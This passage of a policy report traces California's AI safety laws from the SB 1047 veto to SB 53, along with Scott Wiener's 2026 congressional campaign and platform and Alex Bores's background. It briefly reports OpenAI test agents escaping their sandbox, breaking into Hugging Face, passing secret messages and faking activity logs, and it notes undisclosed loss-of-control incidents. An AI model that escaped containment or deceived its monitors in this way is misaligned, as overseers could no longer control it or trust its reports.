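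But this is an argument for covering more models, and the veto left the state with no such rules for any of them. In the same passage Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, which rules for small developers would do even more. Wiener complained, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. A size threshold selects the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities, made by companies that can afford to test for them, without implying that small models are safe. Newsom accepted that logic a year later when he signed SB 53, which also selects companies by computing power and revenue, so a small developer with a dangerous model is still exempt from most of the law.

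He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This would be a good objection to a law about biased hiring software, where the harm depends on the use, but it is weaker here because a model that can help build a weapon has that ability whatever its developer sells it for. The break-in of July 2026 was a hard case for Newsom's approach because the agents escaped from OpenAI's internal tests, and no customer was using them.

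Newsom's complaint about evidence was harder to dismiss in 2024, when the federal AI Safety Institute was still writing its guidance. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and would likely do next. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and pointed out that most of the bill's requirements were to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. A company can revise such a policy as the science improves, so the bill was more adaptable than Newsom acknowledged.

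Wiener had one more grievance, about procedure. He said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

### The pressures on Newsom

Early in the message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state relies heavily on income tax from its highest earners, many of whom work in technology or own shares in it, and it had a large deficit in 2024. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* recounts OpenAI's warning that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California." Even a governor who doubted this warning could worry about it. In June 2025, a release from the Governor of California (2025) still cited the 32 companies, along with the state's rank as the world's fourth-largest economy.

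Technology executives and investors had also supported Newsom's campaigns since his years as mayor of San Francisco. Teri Olle of Economic Security California said the veto showed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry." Her claim is hard to prove because Newsom also had respectable reasons to veto the bill, including a letter from eight House Democrats from California.

Term limits barred Newsom from running for governor again in 2026, and many Democrats expected him to run for president in 2028. A presidential candidate would not want to antagonize the technology industry or appear subservient to it. Newsom signed 18 other AI bills that fall, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), and he paired the veto with a promise to find a better approach. His ambitions probably explain that combination better than they explain the veto alone.

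### The working group and a small bill

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to find the better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had written against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that two of the three had opposed his bill and the third had been more sympathetic.

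In early 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the CalCompute public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. He said he would consider adding more when the working group reported. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0. Wiener then had a bill moving through the legislature that he could expand later in the year, and opponents had little to attack in the meantime.

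The group published a draft in March. According to KALW, the group asked legislators to consider requiring companies to disclose risks, having independent third parties evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers, and assessing the need for a system to notify the government of harmful models. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out on June 17. It endorsed no bill, but it found that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even since March. It recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and outsiders check them.

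That summer Wiener wrote many of the recommendations into SB 53. He could now present them as the conclusions of Newsom's own experts, one of whom had been among SB 1047's best-known critics. This version of the bill was fairly strong. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it protected contractors as well as employees and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer without a new law.

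### The last-minute changes

On September 5, about a week before the legislative session ended, Wiener narrowed the bill again. The California State Assembly's final analysis attributes the changes to "opposition concerns." He dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed the attorney general's power to update definitions and required the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the legislature each year. This made the law less adaptable, although Newsom had asked for adaptability.

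Other changes got less attention but mattered more in 2026. Some kinds of safety incident would now count only if they caused actual harm. Companies would confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and would not have to publish them.

The whistleblower provisions also shrank. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this to bargaining with the industry in the final weeks. Contractors lost their protection, and the law now covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Older California law already protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 added protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but an engineer on a product team who notices such a danger doesn't qualify.

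The Assembly passed the final version 57 to 7, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener later said that he and the governor had worked hard to produce a bill Newsom would sign, a negotiation he felt he had been denied in 2024.

### What changed between the two bills

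Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the earlier bill's thresholds, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the attorney general's role in it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and anyone spending $10 million or more to fine-tune one | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
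| Main duties | Test for critical harms, add safeguards, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat | No new liability for harm |
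| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law, which "didn't fly," and that SB 53 is a transparency law. SB 53's penalties are also smaller by at least a factor of ten. For a model trained with $100 million worth of computing power, the first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which a company at the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in in less than 18 hours.

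That revenue threshold, which was $100 million until the September amendments, applies to the combined revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous year. Companies above it must publish a full framework explaining how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they protect unreleased weights from theft, what they do after an incident, and whether they use outside evaluators. Wiener said companies below it disclose a summary of their safety policy. The Assembly lists more modest requirements for them: a website, a way to contact the company, and each model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers of any size must report critical incidents if they train a model above the computing threshold.

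Even a large company can comply without doing much about safety. The law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject but sets no minimum standard, so Frazier and Rozenshtein asked Wiener whether a developer could simply write that it had no policy. He said yes, but he was relying on customers, employees and reporters to react badly if a leading AI company admitted it did no safety work. He also thought few companies would do this, because the large laboratories already had such policies and had promised governments to keep them.

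The law makes the promises in a company's framework binding and forbids materially false statements about whether the company is keeping them. This lets the state enforce the promises, but it also gives careful lawyers a reason to write vague frameworks that promise little and so are harder to violate.

### Companies that changed position

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly committee named as a supporter. It had supported SB 1047 only tentatively, but it fully endorsed SB 53. It said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on any. The bill also suited Anthropic's interests, since the company already published a safety policy and the law mostly obliged its competitors to do the same. Wiener's office called this a level playing field in *What They Are Saying*, which also quotes several startup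 founders in favor, including Andreas Stuhlmüller, the chief executive of Elicit, who wanted better evidence for policy decisions.

The trade associations changed their positions less, though the California Chamber of Commerce, which had asked for a veto of SB 1047, did not oppose SB 53 outright. By September 2025 Wiener had given the industry much of what it wanted, including the ban on new local rules and a way for the state to recognize federal standards in place of its own.

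OpenAI opposed SB 53 while it was a bill. It changed its position only after the break-in, asking California in August 2026 to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI's request that the state amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards."

### A real gain or an empty law

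The case for the bargain is that legislators know too little about AI to write detailed rules, and SB 53 makes companies supply the missing information. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi, Cuéllar and others (2026), calls the problem an evidence dilemma, because acting early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods, but it makes them show their evidence and gives officials a chance to verify it. The report calls the law a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Cuéllar helped design the approach and has since joined Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of it. However, the report also says the state needs better information on serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models.

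Critics say Wiener gave up the provisions that would have stopped a dangerous release. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the law does not forbid companies to release models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. A company could accurately disclose the danger and release the model anyway. The group also pointed out that agencies can't update the law. This flaw is manageable in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year, but it would be serious in Congress. Wiener nevertheless recommended SB 53 as a national standard in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

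The law also does less than Newsom's working group proposed. The group wanted outsiders to evaluate models, but SB 53 only requires companies to say whether they use outside evaluators. Without such evaluators, "trust, but verify" depends on the state's ability to check the companies' claims itself. The first serious test of that ability came seven months after the law took effect.

### No report required

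OpenAI did not have to tell California about the attack on Hugging Face. Within days, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the law requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody had died or been hurt. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, confirmed at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold."

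The law also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," and KQED read that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and had not asked the agents to hide anything from the company, so the state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. It would still have had to show the greater risk of catastrophe.

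Most of what the public learned came from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to let in. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right that the state would have learned more. The bill required annual audits from 2026, and OpenAI could not have limited a mandatory audit as it limited the investigators. No one knows whether an auditor would have found the flaw before the agents did. In July, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was a strong but unfinished law. By September, he was saying that events had proved the critics of SB 1047 wrong. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated."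 Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing the earlier bill.

The public still cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first anonymized summary until January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

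### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its published framework, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

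OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. But the older policy has no category for loss of control, and agents had escaped from OpenAI's tests two months before. If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, OpenAI plainly failed to do what it said it would do, which is the main thing SB 53 forbids. Even so, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. By early December, there was no public sign that the state had imposed any penalty under the law.

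### California's suit against OpenAI

When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, he relied on laws much older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes at the top. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The last allegation resembles an SB 53 violation, and prosecutors can use a breach of another statute to prove their case because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. But the suit does not depend on SB 53, and Bonta could have brought it even if Newsom had vetoed that bill too.

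The older laws also gave him stronger remedies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, and court orders to stop them. A judge could therefore order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which nobody can do under a disclosure law.

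Bonta's investigation also produced information that SB 53 had not. OpenAI acknowledged to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta says the company is still withholding details. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet tested either account.

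### Newsom's second set of experts

Two days after the suit, Newsom released recommendations that go further than the bill he had vetoed. He had convened a new group of advisers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, an AI law specialist at Johns Hopkins University. Under the proposals listed in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

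SB 1047 included mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement, but not the cap. Standards for every company would also cover the smaller models that Newsom had said Wiener's bill overlooked. He had already signed two bills that year to set up a framework for independent evaluators and a registry of AI auditors, though neither gives the state the new powers. Newsom now also attacks President Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, so the subject has become useful to him in national politics. Most of the recommendations would require legislation, and his term ends in January 2027.

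## Wiener's 2026 race for Congress

On October 22, 2025, about three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener announced that he was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. He had formed an exploratory committee in 2023 but said he would wait until Pelosi retired. He stopped waiting after Saikat Chakrabarti, a progressive former technology executive, began campaigning for the seat. Pelosi announced her retirement two weeks after Wiener entered the race.

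The seat, California's 11th district, covers all of San Francisco except a few southern neighborhoods. About 730,000 people live there, and the median household income is about $143,000. The district is roughly 36 points more Democratic than the country, so the main contest is between Democrats. It is home to many of the companies Wiener had regulated and many of their employees.

### The primary and Pelosi's endorsement

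California puts all the candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the November election, whatever their party. Eight Democrats, two Republicans and an independent ran in the June 2 primary, according to Ballotpedia's *Scott Wiener (D) and Connie Chan (D) advanced from the top-two primary* (2026). Wiener led the polls by so much that the race was mostly a contest for second place, NOTUS (2026) reported. The main contenders for second were Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Connie Chan, a progressive member of the Board of Supervisors.

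Pelosi endorsed Chan on May 19, two weeks before the vote. "I know the Congress, and I know Connie," she said in a statement quoted in ABC30's *State Sen. Scott Wiener advances to general election* (2026). Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047 two years earlier is a weak explanation for her choice. Wiener had declared for her seat before she gave it up, which could have bothered her more than a vetoed state bill.

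She also predicted that Chan would do better than people expected, and *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (Barmann, 2026) credited her with being right. On June 16, with every precinct reporting, Wiener had 95,720 votes, or 40.7 percent, and Chan had 69,823, or 29.7 percent, according to *California Election Results 2026*. Chakrabarti came third with nearly 15 percent in the preliminary results and dropped out, according to *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026). He had spent more than $8 million, according to *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (48 Hills, 2026). That is more than $200 for each vote he received.

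### The November result

Chan conceded on November 4, the day after the general election. Wiener then led by 55.5 percent to 44.5, or 97,876 votes to 78,594, with an estimated 57 percent of the vote counted, according to *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* (Lopez, 2026). Chan expected the gap to narrow but saw no path to victory. *Maps* (Waldron, 2026) shows that about 66 percent of the city's registered voters took part and that Wiener won by his largest margins in neighborhoods where many people voted. He will be the first openly gay person to represent San Francisco in Congress.

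The results provide little evidence that AI changed many votes. Wiener's 55.5 percent in the early count against Chan falls between his results in two state Senate general elections against other progressive Democrats, both held before he had written any AI safety bill. He beat Jane Kim with 51.0 percent in 2016 and Jackie Fielder with 57.1 percent in 2020. The comparison is rough because the Senate district is somewhat larger than the congressional one and Wiener was an incumbent in 2020.

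The primary results suggest the same thing. Chan and Chakrabarti together won about 45 percent in June, and Chan had 44.5 percent when she conceded. Voters could have shifted in many ways to produce that match, but the simplest explanation is that progressives united behind Chan while most other voters chose Wiener. The Intercept (2026) had reported the same division across California in June, when progressive candidates for Congress were trailing more moderate Democrats.

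Housing and Gaza also drew attention in the race. GrowSF's *U.S. House, District 11* (2026), a voter guide from a local political group that endorsed Wiener, compared the candidates on local issues. Wiener supported the mayor's plan to allow more housing and Chan did not, and they also disagreed about drug-free recovery housing. In January, Wiener declined to say whether Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, then said after an uproar that its government was.

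### AI in the campaign

Both candidates wanted to regulate AI but disagreed about how, according to KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026). Wiener campaigned on having already regulated it and published a long list of federal proposals. In her concession statement, Chan said her movement would keep fighting for affordability, immigrant rights and workers' issues.

Neither candidate opposed AI regulation, so the election could test only whether voters who already wanted rules would prefer the candidate who had written some, not whether San Franciscans would punish a politician for supporting regulation. Wiener also led the polls throughout, even after Pelosi endorsed Chan, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026), so he did not need the AI issue to catch up.

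The subject became harder to avoid in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that campaign workers had previously expected only general questions about their candidate's position on AI, but both campaigns' canvassers were now studying for different conversations. This is good evidence that the campaigns thought voters cared, but weaker evidence that anyone changed their vote. In a national survey before the summer, AI had ranked low among voters' concerns, but that ranking was probably most out of date in San Francisco after Coxon's resignation.

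Wiener's campaign launched a satirical chatbot that impersonated Chan, then took it down after it produced jokes about her accent. His platform called for federal disclosure rules on AI-generated political content.

Scott Wiener's campaign also sometimes oversold his record. Its *AI That Benefits Everyone* told voters that SB 1047 had passed the legislature 32 to 1, but that was only the Senate's first vote, before most of the opposition had organized.

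### Who paid for the race

Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18 million in spending to support Wiener and $5 million to support Chan. They also attributed his advantage over Chan to his experience and early start.

More than $3 million of Wiener's support, about a sixth of the $18 million, came from Public First Action, the pro-regulation nonprofit that Anthropic helps to fund. The group almost certainly spent the money independently on his behalf, because federal law does not let an outside group give a candidate anything close to that amount. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review, instead describes it as money the campaign received.

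Opponents criticized the money because of its link to Anthropic. Wiener rejected the criticism and said the group had backed him because no other American lawmaker had introduced and passed AI rules before he did. That is true of frontier safety laws, though Colorado had passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024.

His answer explains why the group chose him, and the dates support it, since he published his first outline in 2023 and Public First did not exist until late 2025. But it doesn't settle whether he would now go easy on Anthropic. The company made its own gift on the condition that the money stay out of elections, which is only limited reassurance.

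Wiener's proposals since the election are better evidence of his independence from Anthropic. He wants to slow the development of new models, Anthropic's main business, and has cited worrying news about the company as a reason to act quickly. A company trying to buy a friendly congressman would be unlikely to choose one who wants to restrict its research, though a skeptic could reply that a limit on development would also protect whichever companies were ahead when it began.

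Wiener's critics on the left worried more about a different set of donors. 48 Hills, a progressive local news site, called him a "corporate Democrat" backed by the technology and real estate industries. The $18 million total combines many kinds of supporters, so it doesn't show how much came from technology investors or what they hoped to get. The charge is strange, given that OpenAI, Google and Meta had tried to defeat his bill, SB 1047, but it has some truth. Many of the industry's local donors had long liked Wiener for his views on housing and startups, and the bill did not end that relationship.

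### The BASED Act and the technology industry

In 2026 Wiener worked with some of the people who had fought him in 2024. He introduced the BASED Act, a state bill to stop trillion-dollar technology companies from stifling smaller competitors. Semafor reported that Garry Tan of Y Combinator, who had opposed SB 1047, backed the bill.

Tan's position is fairly consistent. Y Combinator invests in young companies, many of which must sell their products through platforms owned by their largest competitors. A platform can rank its own product above a startup's, for example, or make the startup's software work badly on its devices. Startup investors therefore have a direct interest in restraining those competitors. Their objection to SB 1047 was also about startups, which depend on open models.

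The BASED Act gave Wiener a way to challenge large companies with the support of small ones, but it did not show that Tan had accepted his views on catastrophic risk. In 2024, large and small companies had mostly opposed Wiener together. His congressional platform continues the challenge to large companies by calling for federal action against dominant companies that shut rival products out of online marketplaces, and for public computing power that startups and universities could use.

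Wiener's platform also offered the labor wing proposals on job losses and electricity bills, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. He proposed expanding unemployment insurance before any wave of layoffs, and argued that AI made Medicare for All more urgent because American workers often lose their health insurance with their jobs. He would fund programs for displaced workers by taxing both the laboratories that make AI and the companies that profit greatly from using it. One of his examples was a drug company that uses AI to create many new medicines. He also promised that households would pay "not one dime more" for electricity or water because of data centers.

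These proposals require more of Congress than his safety rules do, and Congress has for years failed to pass some of them, such as Medicare for All. In the campaign, they let him speak to voters who worry about AI but have never thought about pathogens or escaped models. They did not win over the whole labor movement, parts of which were closer to Chan.

### What he wants from Congress

Wiener's safety platform built on SB 53. His plan would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the federal government, just as they already must report them to California. They would also have to publish their complete model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. Companies could redact real trade secrets, but a federal regulator could read the redacted text.

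"But transparency is not enough," the campaign wrote, and its plan goes well beyond the California law. Developers would have to meet minimum safety standards, with independent outsiders checking compliance and steep fines for companies that failed. If a laboratory repeatedly and deliberately broke the standards, a court could stop its development work until it complied. Wiener also wanted the government to hire more AI experts at salaries competitive with the industry's, because regulators who cannot understand a company's tests have to rely on the company's account of the results.

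Within a month of winning, he was asking for a kill switch requirement in addition to the testing and audits, according to Newsroom America. He also pointed to Representative Ro Khanna's bill for a strong federal regulator. Khanna had signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) paraphrases him as saying at an Axios event in San Francisco on December 3 that Congress should block recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards exist, "if ever" they do. He also called for a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, development and training.

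| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Campaign platform (2026) | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority | A board within an existing state agency | A state office receives reports | A new federal regulator under civilian control | A strong federal regulator |
| Outside checks | Annual audits | None | Independent checks against minimum standards | Testing and audits |
| Power to stop a company | Shutdown requirement; no release if the risk is unreasonable | None | Courts can halt development after repeated, willful violations | Shutdown requirement; no self-improving AI without strong safeguards |
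| Computing power | Helps decide which models the bill covers | Helps decide which companies the law covers | No limit | A cap on research, development and training |

The cap would limit model development itself, whereas the computing thresholds in the two state bills only identify which models or companies have duties. Under those bills, a company can train as large a model as it likes if it follows the rules. Companies use their chips partly to build new models and partly to run existing ones for customers, and Wiener wants the computing power to go to consumer products and safety research. A company could keep selling its current chatbot to more people but could not devote the same chips to building a successor.

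This would be hard to enforce. The same chips can do both jobs, so a regulator would need detailed and reliable records of what each data center was doing. The exemption for safety research would also need a careful definition, because making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more capable. The cap would also give opponents a stronger version of their 2024 argument about China. SB 1047 would have required companies to test their models, which costs little compared with training them, while a cap would deliberately slow American laboratories whether or not foreign ones slowed too.

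The effect of the ban on self-improvement depends even more on its wording. Newsom's advisers defined recursive self-improvement in November as an AI system designing its own successor without human input. Wiener could ban that without stopping much of what laboratories do now. In the MIT Technology Review interview, the term covered any AI that contributes meaningfully to its own advancement, which could include ordinary research in which engineers use a model to write and test code for the next one. Wiener called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control," which fits the first definition much better than the second.

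### What changed after 2024

In 2024 Wiener presented SB 1047 as a modest bill that would make companies keep promises they had already made. He left out licensing because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train. A cap on training and a ban on self-improving systems would have the government make at least some of those decisions. As recently as February 2026, he was recommending SB 53 as a national standard, and it contains neither measure.

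Wiener's explanation is that the danger has come much closer. In the November interview, he cited a report that the nonprofit METR had published the day before. Many readers took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement. Wiener called it "very concerning" and said, "We need to slow this down." By then OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, and California's new law had not required OpenAI to report it. Wiener had accepted a disclosure law as a first step, and these events gave him good reason to conclude that disclosure was too weak.

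His circumstances had also changed. In Sacramento he needed the signature of a governor who worried about driving away the state's richest industry. Companies could also have avoided a state limit on training more easily, by training their models in another state, while a federal limit would cover the whole country. And he had just won a safe seat, so a bold proposal carried little political risk. These changes made it easier for him to propose strong rules, but they don't explain why he chose a block on self-improvement and a cap on training. Neither was in his campaign platform, and both address a concern he stressed in interviews after the election.

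His view of preemption has changed least. He opposes broad federal preemption and describes states as laboratories for policy, an argument he has made in some form since the 2018 net neutrality fight. The word "broad" leaves him some room to compromise. Brad Carson of Public First would let a comprehensive federal system replace state laws. Wiener could probably accept a narrower trade in which a strong federal law replaced SB 53 but left states free to regulate other uses of AI.

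### A freshman in the new majority

Wiener takes office on January 3, 2027, and wants Congress to take strong action on AI within 100 days, by about mid-April. He joins a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively, but Pho (2026) wrote in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* that it was unclear how much influence a first-term member would have.

Wiener chaired the budget committee in the California Senate, and more than half of the bills he introduced in 2023 and 2024 became law. He will be one of 435 members in the House, where party leaders control committee seats and committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing. Leaders and chairs have usually served for years. He says he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. That seat would let him question company executives, even if the committee could not send a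 bill to the floor.

President Trump is a larger obstacle. He has called concerns about catastrophic risk from AI a "hoax," and he could veto any bill that passed. Wiener said he was only "cautiously optimistic" and hoped it would not take a disaster to spur the president to act. Democrats have something to offer, since Republicans who want to override state AI laws now need Democratic support. But a deal would require Wiener to support some preemption and Republicans to accept far more regulation than they have so far.

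## Alex Bores and the writing of the RAISE Act

Alex Bores was 34 and beginning his second two-year term in the New York State Assembly when he introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. He had worked in technology for almost a decade and had a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning, whereas Wiener had learned about AI risk from people who built the models.

Bores's interest in politics came from unions. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), he recalled that when he was in second grade, Disney locked out his father, who worked on graphics and replays for *Monday Night Football*, during a dispute over health care. His father took him to the picket line. At Cornell, Bores studied industrial and labor relations and joined a student campaign to make Nike compensate 1,800 workers in Honduras whom its contractors had laid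 off without severance pay. The university decided to drop its Nike contracts, and about three weeks later Nike paid. Bores thought about becoming a lawyer, took a job with a firm that prepared economic experts for trials, and found that he liked working with data.

### Palantir and the reason he left

Bores joined Palantir, which sells software for combining scattered data, in November 2014. He started as a data scientist and was helping to lead its federal government business when he left in March 2019, according to City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). His clients included the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs. He told Klein that he saw the work as a way to make government more effective while protecting civil liberties. Palantir's managers at the time regarded AI as marketing and thought the value came from the slow work of organizing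 data, so Bores probably learned more there about government contracts than about AI.

Bores says he quit over Palantir's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which he never worked on. He wanted the company to add a clause forbidding the use of its software for deportations, but executives refused. He had worked with a similar clause in his own contract with the Justice Department, which required both sides to agree on which kinds of cases to work on. When Trump appointees asked in 2017 for help with civil immigration cases, he says he turned them down.

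Bores said in 2022 that he had quit when Palantir decided to renew its ICE contract without his safeguards, but the renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left. His spokesperson told City & State that he had seen it coming. Palantir had worked with ICE since before Bores arrived, and he stayed for about two years after The Intercept reported in 2017 that ICE's deportation arm was using the company's software.

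Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) raised further doubts. As Klein summarized the story, Bores gave burnout and travel as his reasons for leaving in his exit interview, but shortly before he left, the human resources department had warned him about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker. Bores denied that anyone had accused him of harassment or disciplined him. He said he had retold a client's presentation about how people use tissues, and that the department spoke to him once and then dropped the matter. He also said the reporter had not seen the interview notes.

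None of this disproves his account. People often object to a policy for a long time before they find another job and leave, and they can also be tired of traveling. Bores says several current Palantir employees have confirmed that he objected to the ICE work. The evidence that ICE was his only reason for leaving is weaker.

Bores then worked at Merlon.ai, a now-defunct startup that sold banks software for detecting money laundering. There he used early versions of transformers, the design behind today's language models. He did not expect them to improve as quickly as they did. "The products that I was working with were not that great," he said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025).

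### A seat on the East Side

In 2022, an Assembly seat opened in the part of Manhattan where Bores had grown up. Friends pointed out that he could leave after a term or two if he disliked the job, but he could not choose when the seat would next open. He won a contested primary and then the general election.

Bores described his district to Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a long podcast interview from the spring of 2025. It covers much of the East Side from 34th Street to 93rd and is the wealthiest in the state, although 40 percent of its renters spend more than a third of their income on rent. He doubted that AI would rank near the top of his constituents' concerns. But when he mentioned his background, they usually thanked him, because AI frightened them and they were glad someone was thinking about it.

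While campaigning, Bores told voters he would be the first Democrat with a computer science degree to hold office in New York. They often answered "So what?", he said in City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations* (2025). ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the election, and he says nobody has given him that answer since.

One of Bores's early technology laws stopped employers from claiming inventions that workers make on their own time. The technology industry supported the bill, even though it limited companies, because he copied California's rule exactly and companies had nothing new to comply with. He also pushed state agencies to adopt cloud computing. Another of his bills would protect companies from legal trouble when they test whether their own models can produce child sexual abuse material, since they might otherwise avoid such tests.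 He was more surprised by the resistance to his bill promoting C2PA, a free standard that the industry itself had developed for labeling where an image or recording came from.

By March 2025 Bores had about eight priority bills on AI. Most state AI bills dealt with existing harms, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. He said he chose catastrophic risk for the RAISE Act because few other legislators were working on it. Wiener gave a similar reason for SB 1047. A companion bill to the RAISE Act would instead have made developers strictly liable for harm, so they would have had to pay even if they had been careful.

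### Drafts for the laboratories

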